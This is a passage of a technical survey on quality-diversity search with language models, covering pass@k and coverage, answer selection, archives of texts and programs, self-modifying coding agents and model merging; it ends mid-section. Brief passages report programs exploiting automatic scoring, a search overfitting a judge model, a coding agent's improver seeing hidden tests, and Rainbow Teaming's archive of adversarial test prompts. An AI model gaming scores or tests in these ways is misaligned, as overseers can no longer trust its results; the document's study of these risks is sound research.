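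Removing the answer options appears to make the questions much harder. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 scored 82% on the ordinary MMLU benchmark and 50% on the one without options. The comparison is rough because the benchmark without options also has fewer questions and a tight length limit.

The judge's errors affect coverage more than they affect average accuracy. Suppose the judge accepts 2% of wrong answers. If eight models all get a question wrong and the judge's errors are independent, it will accept at least one of the answers with probability 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. Rejecting a right answer affects coverage less, because another model's right answer may still count. Judge errors therefore tend to inflate coverage more as the team grows. They may also favour diverse teams, because the judge is more likely to accept at least one of eight different wrong answers than a single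 wrong answer repeated eight times.

Automatic tests remove the need for a judge model, but they can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In their set of 122 programming contest problems, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

*INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice questions out of pass@k. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of medical records, uses a stricter version of pass@k on tasks with few possible labels. It requires correct answers to be frequent and the model to be confident in them, so one lucky guess is not enough.

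### Does pass@k measure ability or luck?

In 2025 researchers began to disagree about what a high pass@k means. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k, the number of attempts, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already reach but reduced the range of problems they could solve.

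One objection is that the base models may have had more luck. If each attempt has any chance of success, however small, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. A base model got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts, but 100 random guesses among 30 values would include the right one 97% of the time.

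Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ on each attempt. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving every problem, while model B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. When τ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, A's Cover@τ falls from 1 to 0, while B's stays at 0.5.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

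> pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ · Cover@τ dτ

The weights are equal at k = 1, but at k = 100 about 63% of the weight falls on τ below 0.01, so problems the model almost never solves largely determine the result. On mathematics problems unlike those used in training, Dragoi and colleagues' base model covered 14.9% at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8, while the best trained model covered 33.6% and 23.3%, respectively.

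Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used a language model to check the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts k up to 1,024. The result depends on the checker, which can approve bad reasoning given enough attempts.

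Luck can't explain all of these results. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They found one for 5 of 6 problems from a much harder competition. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school problems and judged it sound in 96.

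Later results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow what a model can solve. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), three training methods beat the base model at every k up to 32. At k = 32, they scored 69% to 74% and the base model scored 63%, though the base model might still have overtaken them at a higher k. In *INFUSER*, a trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to k = 128 on four mathematics benchmarks but fell behind after k = 4 on general reasoning. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. The small batches of attempts used in training often contain no correct solution to these problems, so there is nothing correct to reinforce.

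How much luck matters depends on k, the number of attempts, and on the number of plausible answers. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because flawed reasoning is more likely to produce the right answer by chance at larger values. On open-ended questions, a team of eight models gets far fewer answers right by chance than a single model does in 8,192 attempts.

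A related question is whether to train models for pass@k directly. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues against it. For a single problem, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of p multiplied by

> k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

Training for pass@k therefore pushes the model in the same direction on that problem as training for pass@1, but by a different amount. If p is 0.9 and k is 8, the multiplier is less than a millionth, so training does almost nothing to make the model more reliable. If p is close to 0, the multiplier is close to k, but the samples will probably contain no right answer to learn from. Yu concludes that pass@k is useful for diagnosis but unsuitable as a training objective. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that the extra weight on hard problems can reduce pass@1 if improving on them makes the model worse at others.

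Yu's argument doesn't rule out selecting a population for its task coverage, which requires no gradient. But a question that no candidate solves still gives no reason to prefer one candidate over another.

### Picking the right answer

A team with high coverage is of little use to someone who can't tell which of its answers is right. The share of questions that the team finally gets right is

> success rate = task coverage × chance of picking a right answer when there is one.

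If a population has 90% coverage and a correct answer is selected for 70% of the covered problems, its success rate is 63%, lower than that of a single model with 70% accuracy.

Best-of-N selection means choosing one final answer from N candidates. There are several ways to do it:

- **A verifier**, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, runs each candidate. If it makes no mistakes, the success rate equals coverage.
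- **A single judge** reads all N answers at once and picks one.
- **Pairwise rounds** work like a knockout tournament, in which a judge compares two answers at a time and the winners advance.
- **A reward model**, a network trained to score answers, rates each candidate, and the highest score wins.

Dai and colleagues selected answers using pairwise rounds for multiple-choice questions, a single judge for mathematics and a reward model for code. The pairwise and single judges saw only the final answers, not the reasoning. If only one of eight answers is right and the judge prefers it 80% of the time, it wins all three rounds of the tournament with probability 0.8³, or about 51%.

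The gap between coverage and success can widen as the number of samples grows. When Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried selecting answers by majority vote, with a reward model, and by votes weighted by the reward model. The largest improvement in success rate from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting can't select a right answer that appears in 1% of samples when a wrong answer is more common.

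### The same number of attempts

Any team of eight models has an advantage over one model that answers once, because the team gets eight attempts. Showing that the differences between its models are useful requires comparing the team with eight samples from the original models it was built from.

For example, suppose half the questions are about mathematics and half about history. Model A solves 90% of the mathematics and 10% of the history, and model B does the reverse. If their errors are independent, one answer from each covers 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91% of the questions on average. Two samples from A cover 99% of the mathematics but only 19% of the history, or 59% overall. If both models had a 50% chance on every question, two samples would cover 75% whether they came from one model or both. Specialisation therefore raises coverage by 16 percentage points over two equally good generalists.

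Dai and colleagues include this kind of baseline by sampling the original general-purpose model three or eight times. With Qwen2, eight samples from the original model covered 71.2% of the questions, slightly more than the 70.2% covered by eight evolved models. They also tested eight samples split among the three starting models, which separates the benefit of evolution from the benefit of starting with different specialists. Their comparisons with GPT-4o and other large models use only one answer per question from each large model, so we can't tell from them whether diversity or the number of attempts made the difference.

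*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of mixing model configurations from the effect of having more outputs. It measures how much of the variety in human answers language models reproduce, which it also calls coverage. A mixture of ten configurations had higher coverage than the average single configuration with the same total number of outputs. Keeping all the outputs from all ten raised coverage further, but used ten times as many outputs. The equal-budget result doesn't show whether the mixture would beat the best single configuration.

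*Oracle, will I ever learn?* (2026) studies models that predict missing links in networks of facts. Groups that mixed different kinds of models did not systematically beat the best group of a single kind, though one mixed group had a modest advantage on every dataset.

Sampling can also make identical models look like specialists. If two copies of a model have a 50% chance on every question and each answers once, their skill vectors will differ on about half the questions. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, tested for this with five versions of a vision-language model that differed only in their random training seed. Each version answered 240 geometry problems 16 times. Cakiroglu and colleagues counted a problem as covered if a version was right at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best version for each problem appeared to cover 11.3 percentage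 points more than using the best single version for all of them.

They then randomly split the 80 results for each problem into five groups of 16, as if the versions were identical. The same calculation still gave an average advantage of 9.6 points, so most of the apparent specialisation could have been noise. The test might have missed a small real difference, since it detected a true advantage of about 5 points in only half of the simulations. When they trained the versions on different data with a stronger method, the test found real specialisation.

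## Archives of texts, programs and coding agents

In most of the robot experiments, the search changes the parents' weights at random, and engineers write the quality function and the descriptor. These methods don't suit short stories, because changing random letters ruins a story and nobody can write a formula that separates romance from horror or good stories from bad ones. A language model can instead rewrite the parent, score the child and assign it to a cell, and the rest of the loop can stay the same as in MAP-Elites. The model's weights stay fixed while the search evolves a text, a program or the code around the model.

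This line of work began in 2022 with *Evolution through Large Models*, by Lehman, Gordon and colleagues. *Evolution through Large Models* used a language model trained on code to edit Python programs that designed walking robots, and sorted the robots into a grid by height, width and mass. The model's only role was to edit the programs. It is a better mutation operator than random changes because most random edits stop a program from running, whereas the model tends to make edits that a programmer might make.

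A language model can also work from many parents at once. In *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024) show the model a sample of the archive, one line per agent. For a walker, a line might read "300: 60, 58: 12, 7, 41", which gives its quality, two foot-contact percentages and three parameters. The last line gives only a desired quality, about 20% above the best in the sample, and a desired descriptor, such as one from an empty cell. The model completes the line with new parameters. On mathematical functions, a simulated arm and a six-legged robot, the method usually did better than MAP-Elites, especially at finding high-quality agents.

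### Stories scored by a language model

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, gave all three jobs to language models. One of their tasks was to write short stories about a spy and a politician. The descriptor placed each story on a scale from romance to horror, on a scale from happy to tragic ending, or on both. The search works like this:

1. Show a language model three hand-written stories and have it write the first candidates.
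2. Pick a stored story at random and put it in a prompt that presents it as an example. The model continues with a new story that tends to resemble the examples it has seen.
3. Ask a second model, the judge, whether this is a good story on the requested topic. The probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" determine the quality, which is at most 1.
4. Ask the judge whether the story is a romance or a horror story, and whether it ends happily or tragically. These probabilities determine the cell.
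5. Store the story if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the story already there.

The cells are narrower near the ends of each scale because the judge's probabilities don't change evenly as a story becomes more romantic or more frightening.

Bradley and colleagues compared this search with four simpler ways of prompting the same model, running each five times for 2,000 iterations. By the judge's scores, the archive had a significantly higher QD-score than all four, both for stories and for short opinion pieces about eating vegetables. On the grid that used both story scales, a search that kept only the 100 best texts found the best single story more often but filled fewer cells.

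Six co-authors and colleagues then rated five texts from one run of each method without knowing which method produced them. Two people read each text, rated it from 1 to 5 and chose a category, such as romance, horror or neither. The human QD-score below adds up the ratings over the categories the readers found, on a rescaled range. The figures are averages over three tasks.

| Method | Human QD-score | Average rating |
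|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Same three examples every time | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Same three examples in random order | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Examples from the 100 best texts so far | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Examples from all earlier texts | 0.606 | 3.30 |

The archive's clear lead nearly disappears in the readers' ratings. Readers found its texts about as good and varied as texts sampled from one fixed prompt, and gave the fixed prompt's texts a higher average rating. Five texts are too few to show how many cells each method filled, so the ratings don't rule out a larger difference across the whole archive, but the only evidence for that difference comes from the judge model.

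A minimal criterion can narrow the gap between novelty search and the archive. Bradley and colleagues also ran novelty search with the judge's descriptors, using only texts above a quality threshold as examples. On the grid with both story scales, its QD-score came close to the archive's late in the run, but rose more slowly and varied more between runs. The threshold made no difference to novelty search on the other tasks.

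A further experiment used GPT-4 to write, rate and classify poems on a grid of five genres and five tones. With 200 poems per run, rewriting archived poems reached a QD-score of 130, compared with 76 for writing unrelated poems and 99 for repeatedly rewriting one seed poem. Rewriting archived poems still left some cells empty, including several for limericks. When Bradley and colleagues then named a random genre and tone in each request, this method did about as well as asking for a new poem of that genre and tone.

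That result points to a difference between texts and robots. A user can ask a capable model for a mysterious limerick, but nobody can compute the weights of a robot's controller directly from a desired behaviour. An archive of texts is therefore useful mainly when the model can't reliably produce what the request describes, or when the user wants new poems to develop the imagery of earlier ones.

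*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses an archive of test prompts for language models, sorted into cells by risk category and style. A judge model compares each new prompt with the one already in its cell and selects which to keep.

### Four models searching together

A language model writes some kinds of program more readily than others, so a search that uses only one model may keep missing the same cells. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested whether a team of different models fills more of the archive. The programs compete in Core War, a game played in a simulated computer whose memory is a ring of 8,000 instructions. Each program tries to crash the others by overwriting them. At every moment of a battle between N programs, the survivors share N points equally, and a program's quality is its average share. With four programs, each gets 1 if they all survive to the end, and a program that quickly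 eliminates the other three gets nearly 4.

One axis of the archive is the program's length multiplied by its average survival time, and the other is the share of memory the program touches. The baseline is Digital Red Queen, a 2026 system by Kumar and colleagues that runs MAP-Elites with one language model on one node. It calls the model 250 times per round, using about 10% of the calls to write new programs from scratch and the rest to modify randomly chosen elites. The best program of each round becomes an opponent in later rounds, so the competition gets harder.

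The team has four nodes with 62 calls each, so the total is almost the same. After each round, every node sends its best program to the others. Each receiving node adds the program to its opponents and stores it if the program's cell in its archive is empty. Donaghy and Rastogi compared four nodes running different models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) with four nodes running copies of one model. At the end, they merged the four archives, keeping the best program in each cell.

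| Search | Archive coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model, merged | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models, merged | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the calls among four copies lowered coverage slightly, while splitting them among different models raised it by more than 17 percentage points. The difference therefore comes from mixing the models and not from running four nodes. When a node in the mixed team received a program, it landed in an empty cell 42% to 48% of the time, depending on the node's model. Among copies, this happened 9% to 35% of the time. (One figure caption in the paper credits the four copies with the highest QD-score, which contradicts these figures and the abstract.)

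The QD-scores are harder to compare than the coverage because quality depends on the opponents, and nodes in a team also fight programs that the other nodes sent. A battle with more programs has more points to share, which may explain part of both teams' lead over the single node. It wouldn't explain the gap between the two teams, because both exchange programs.

Donaghy and Rastogi also tested the champions against a fixed set of human-written programs. For all four models, the champion did best when its node belonged to the mixed team. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, it won or drew against 85% of them in the mixed team, 82.5% in a team of copies and 77.5% alone. Several such differences are smaller than the variation between runs. It is unclear from the published coverage figures whether the mixed team beats the best single model or only the average one. Donaghy and Rastogi tested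 only one task, Core War.

### AlphaEvolve's program database

Many users of program search want one excellent program and keep an archive only as a source of stepping stones. AlphaEvolve, introduced by Google DeepMind (2025) for scientific and algorithmic problems, works this way. A fast language model and a more powerful one from the same family propose changes to programs. Automatic evaluators run and score the changed programs, and a program database selects material for later prompts. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), some of the evolved programs are search procedures. The evaluator gives each a fixed amount of time and scores it by the best mathematical construction it finds.

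According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's developers mention MAP-Elites and island models as inspiration but give few details about how the database selects programs. An island model keeps several separate populations that occasionally exchange their best members, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, combines the two ideas. A new program joins its parent's island and competes for a cell there, with cells defined by features such as code complexity. The search also draws some parents from a separate list of the top scorers across all islands.

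*Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) recounts that AlphaEvolve often matched the best known result on a set of 67 mathematical problems and sometimes improved on it. Those results don't show how much the database contributed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tests this more directly in a similar open-source system by comparing a regular grid, an archive with Voronoi cells and a population that keeps the top scorers. Only the two archives surpassed AlphaEvolve's published results, and the Voronoi version had the best average score and needed the fewest samples.

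### Coding agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model together with the code that gives it tools and instructions, and the agent can edit that code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds an archive of agents that edit their own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on programming tasks instead.

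A run starts with one simple agent that can execute commands and overwrite whole files. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changes. The system repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have another model, o1, read the record of a task that the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents get a further 140.
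5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

The last step is a minimal criterion. A child that solves fewer tasks than its parent still gets in, as a possible stepping stone. There are no cells or behaviour descriptor, and the archive never removes an agent. The system therefore has no direct measure of how different its agents are, and variety comes from spreading reproduction among them. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

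> w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that met the criterion. For example, suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Children in the archive | w | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

B is more likely to reproduce than A, which solves more tasks but already has four children. C still has a chance of reproducing despite its poor score.

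Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 children on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software issues in Python, while Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. They compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
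| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version that always modifies the latest agent is a weak comparison, because it doesn't select for quality and one bad change handicaps every later agent. The last row is a better test of the stepping-stone argument, because that version optimizes directly for the highest score. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench Verified and 8 points lower on Polyglot. In three runs on Polyglot, the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck in a single run of the full system probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The best SWE-bench agent also descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents.

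The fourth row tests whether self-modification helps. When the starting agent made every change, 32.5% of the children met the criterion, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Improved agents therefore seem better at producing working children, though both figures are low for such a basic requirement.

The changes were the kind a software engineer might make. Agents gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages, and began using best-of-N selection, in which an agent makes several attempts at a task and a model chooses the best. Some of the improvement therefore comes from using more attempts per task. A full run on SWE-bench Verified took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Runs that always modified the latest agent, or always used the starting agent to make changes, cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison holds the number of children equal but not the spending.

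The best agent's Polyglot score also fell, from 38.0% to 30.7%, when Zhang and colleagues moved from the small set of tasks used in the search to the full benchmark. The starting agent stayed at 14%, so part of the best agent's lead on the small set was probably luck.

In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, "SWE-bench Verified", September 2026). The score of 50% is therefore a poor measure of ability. The comparison between versions is less affected, because they all used the same model and tests.

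The best SWE-bench agent kept its advantage when Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model inside it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, where they had used o3-mini to test the agents, changing the model removed most of the benefit. The best agent beat the starting agent by only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the improvements therefore carry over to other models, but others may only make up for the weaknesses of one model.

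Later systems changed parent selection and evaluation. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses agents by how well their descendants perform, much like the curiosity score of Cully and Demiris. The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves agents and their evaluators together. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that the system's developers consider the work preliminary.

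### Training on an archive of solutions

An archive can also help train a model after the search ends. *EliteReplay* uses one to keep reinforcement learning from narrowing the range of solutions a model produces. It stores different correct database queries before training and replays them during training.

Each question has its own archive, with cells defined by the labelled approach and by structural features such as nested queries. The search picks an approach that the archive lacks and prompts the untrained base model to write a query using it, given a stored query that preferably uses a different approach. If the new query is correct, it goes into the cell for the approach it uses, even if that isn't the one requested. A shorter correct query replaces a longer one. This search more than doubled the number of cells filled by the initial samples.

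During training, the model minimises

> 0.95 × reinforcement learning loss + 0.05 × replay loss.

The replay loss is high when the model gives the stored queries a low probability, so training penalises the model for losing them. The experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 questions, 1,000 of which had archives. The trained model answered 52.5% of new questions correctly with one attempt, compared with 25.3% before training. The table shows results with 128 attempts. Its last column counts the correct strategies per question, where a strategy is a distinct query structure.

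| Training method | Questions solved at least once | Correct strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| Training on the archive first, then reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| Replay of ordinary correct samples | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| Replay of the archive | 74.8% | 9.1 |

Replaying ordinary correct samples during training raised the number of strategies from 3.0 to 7.4, and using the archive raised it to 9.1, so most of the gain came from replay. The archive didn't increase the share of questions solved, because pass@k counts a question as solved once the model finds one correct strategy.

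The extra strategies are useful when a question is ambiguous. For example, "employees of a department" could mean current employees or everyone who ever worked there. On questions with two valid readings, the model trained with EliteReplay produced correct queries for both in 27.0% of cases, compared with 4.2% after reinforcement learning alone and 14.2% for the best competing method. The base model did so in 37.0% of cases, so training still reduced variety. The method has been tested only with this one small model and only on database queries.

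### Errors in the labels and scores

How much harm a language model's mistakes can do depends on which measurements it supplies:

| Archive | Source of the quality score | Source of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | judge model | judge model |
| Core War programs | simulated battles | simulated battles |
| Self-modifying agents | programming tests | no cells |
| Database queries | correct result, then length | labelling model and structural features |

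Mislabelled texts can make an archive look more varied than it is. Suppose a search generates 100 similar romances and the judge labels about five of them as horror. Those texts compete for horror cells, and any that land in empty cells raise coverage. If one of them has a quality of 0.99, a real horror story with a quality of 0.95 can't replace it in that cell.

In Bradley and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with a human reader on a text's category 73% of the time. Two human readers agreed with each other equally often, so many of the disagreements involved texts that are hard to classify. When both readers chose the same non-neutral category, the judge agreed with them 95% of the time. Labels are therefore fairly reliable for clear examples but less so for texts in the cells in between.

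EliteReplay instead limits the damage from labelling errors by counting the final strategies with a fixed rule based on each query's structure. A labelling model still guides the search, so an error can waste effort or leave a useful query out of the archive, but it can't inflate the reported number of strategies.

Errors in the quality score are more serious because the search selects for them. Each cell keeps the text with the highest score, which may be the best text or one that the judge overrates. Bradley and colleagues found that the judge's scores generally rose with human ratings, but not among the highest scores, from 0.995 to 1. In that range, the search can keep raising its QD-score without producing texts that readers prefer.

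Several experiments showed signs of this. When the search started without hand-written examples, its QD-scores were not clearly different from those of the normal search, but the human QD-score fell from 0.772 to 0.383. Replacing the judge with a measure of similarity to a description of the task worked worse still. For the opinion pieces, the description was "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the highest-scoring texts nearly repeated it. The judge can also miss real improvements. Larger writing models did not raise the QD-score, although readers rated their stories higher (4.03 for the largest model and 3.43 for the smallest).

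Bradley and colleagues suggest using several judge models, hoping they have different weaknesses. This would help less if the models had learned the same preferences from similar training data.

Programs can exploit automatic scoring too. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a second agent that reviews each program and rejects those that exploit the scoring function. This review is a minimal criterion that depends on a model's judgement, so it can also be wrong. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that suggests improvements sees the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could suggest changes that only help with those tests. Zhang and colleagues looked for such changes by hand and found none.

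### Searching with thirty candidates

The archive for the six-legged robot took 40 million evaluations. Searches that use language models often run far fewer, especially if testing each candidate takes a lot of computation. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) tested only 30 candidates per run. Each candidate is a pair of programs, one that determines what a learning agent observes and one that calculates its reward. To test a pair, they trained new agents with it, usually three times, and measured how often the agents succeeded at the task.

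Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the programs, and a grid sorts them by the number of observed values and the size of the reward program. In the grid-world tasks, each candidate first gets a short training run, and only those with a success rate above a threshold between 1% and 5% go on to full training. This saves computation but may discard interfaces with which agents learn slowly at first.

Jaswal and colleagues compared the search with 30 programs that the same model wrote independently, without seeing any earlier results:

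| Task | Average of 30 independent programs | Best program from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Place one object next to another | 2.1% | 97% |
| Complete several steps across rooms | 0.8% | 76% |
| Keep a four-legged robot balanced | 21.5% | 55% |
| Follow a moving point with a robot arm | 10.9% | 67% |

Comparing an average with a maximum exaggerates the difference, but even the best independent program fell far short on every task. Feedback therefore helps a great deal, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the archive, because the search also gives the model the parent program's results, the best programs so far and recent error messages. Testing the archive would require a comparison with a search that gives the same feedback but always modifies the best program so far.

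The archive also has little effect on selection in such a short run, as with any grid with many cells and few evaluations. The archive typically ended with 15 to 20 filled cells, so at least half of the 30 candidates entered an empty cell and had no existing program to beat. Most of the selection for quality came from the choice of parents, which favoured high-scoring programs from the whole archive 70% of the time.

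Short runs are also unreliable. On the task with several rooms, two of five runs found programs that reached 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%. Luck can inflate search scores. When Jaswal and colleagues used the best program for the robot arm to train ten new agents for the same number of steps, the success rate fell from 67% to 45%.

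## Evolving language model weights by merging

The searches in the previous section evolve texts and programs but leave the language model's weights unchanged. A search can also evolve the weights, so that every agent in the archive is a different model. Random changes to the weights, the simplest way to make a new model from an existing one, rarely improve a model that has billions of weights and is already well trained for the task.

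### Random changes to billions of weights

Suppose a model would improve if its weights moved in one particular direction. In a space of d dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction, or about 1/89,000 for a model with 8 billion weights. The rest of the step changes the model in other ways, and if the model is already well tuned, the combined effect is usually harmful.

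In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, making 30 randomly altered copies at each step. At first many copies did better than the parent, but partway through training almost none did. The parent still improved because the method, an evolution strategy like POET's, updates it with a weighted average of all 30 changes and discards the copies. Averaging preserves the small useful part of each change and shrinks the rest by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) also reports strong results from this kind of search with billions of weights. But an archive stores individual copies, so it wouldn't benefit from averaging and would mostly collect models worse than their parents.

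Random changes to a model's weights can be more useful before fine-tuning. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) randomly altered pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that a larger share of the changes helped in larger models. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, so the altered models were specialists. They made up to 5,000 altered copies, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among them.

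Most of the gain seems to come from choosing good candidates and combining their varied answers, rather than from better weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues got similar gains without changing the weights, by giving each copy of a model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. With 1,000 candidates and a vote among the best 50, one model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 63.3% to 74.7% with altered weights and to 81.3% with random token preferences. A single model with averaged weights scored 62.0%.

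Merging avoids blind changes by starting from two models that work. Fine-tuning has already produced changes that help each model, so the search only covers ways to combine them.

### Task vectors and crossover

A task vector is what fine-tuning changed, meaning a model's weights θ minus the weights of the base model it started from:

> τ = θ − θ_base

Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, use task vectors for crossover. They add a weighted sum of the two parents' task vectors to the base:

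> θ_child = θ_base + [ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂)] · τ₁ + [ω₂ / (ω₁ + ω₂)] · τ₂

The random numbers ω₁ and ω₂ set each parent's share, and dividing by their sum makes the shares add up to 1. For example, take "models" with only two weights:

| Model | Weights | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Coding expert | (4, 5) | (2, 0) |
| Database expert | (2, 9) | (0, 4) |
| Child with equal shares | (3, 7) | (1, 2) |
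| Child with 75% from the coding expert | (3.5, 6) | (1.5, 1) |

Because the shares add up to 1, the base cancels out of the formula, and the child is a weighted average of its parents. Every child therefore lies on the straight line through (4, 5) and (2, 9). No choice of shares can produce (4, 9), which would keep both experts' changes in full.

Kuroki and colleagues allow negative shares, which would put the child beyond one of its parents. But they draw ω₁ and ω₂ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.03, so the shares rarely differ from one half by more than two or three percentage points. Even after repeated merging, the descendants of three experts all stay inside the triangle that the experts form.

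This limit applies to the weights, but a child whose weights lie between those of its parents can still score higher than both. In the experiments below, a model made by plainly averaging the weights of three experts solved 72.9% of the coding problems, while the coding expert solved 70.4%.

### Mutation by singular value decomposition

To get outside the triangle, CycleQD mutates each child after crossover. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value:

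> W = σ₁ · u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ · u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each pattern takes one combination of the matrix's inputs and sends it to one combination of its outputs. The mutation works like this:

1. Subtract the base weights from the child's weights to get its task vector, and split that into its separate matrices.
2. Decompose each matrix into patterns.
3. Multiply each singular value by its own random factor.
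4. Put the matrices back together and add the base weights.

Suppose the child's task vector (1, 2) is the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix whose other entries are 0. Its singular values are 2 and 1. Multiplying the 2 by 1.3 and the 1 by 1.2 changes the task vector to (1.2, 2.6) and the child's weights to (3.2, 7.6), which are no longer on the line between the parents.

The paper is unclear about how much the mutation scales each singular value. The mutation draws a number between 0 and 0.3 for each pattern, and the printed formula multiplies the pattern's singular value by that number, which would remove at least 70% of what fine-tuning changed. But Kuroki and colleagues describe the mutation as adding perturbations, which fits factors between 1 and 1.3 better.

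This mutation needs far fewer random choices than changing every weight separately. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights but at most 4,096 patterns. Kuroki and colleagues think changing every weight separately gives the search so much freedom that it overfits the problems used for selection.

Dai and colleagues later generalised the mutation. They use the same crossover but decompose the child's complete weight matrices, including what came from the base model. They then add random noise to the first k singular values, which belong to the strongest patterns, and leave the others unchanged:

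> σᵢ′ = σᵢ + wᵢ for i ≤ k, with wᵢ drawn from a normal distribution around 0

If the singular values are 5, 2 and 0.5 and k = 2, a mutation might change them to 5.1, 1.9 and 0.5. Both versions change only how strongly each pattern counts, not the patterns themselves.

### CycleQD

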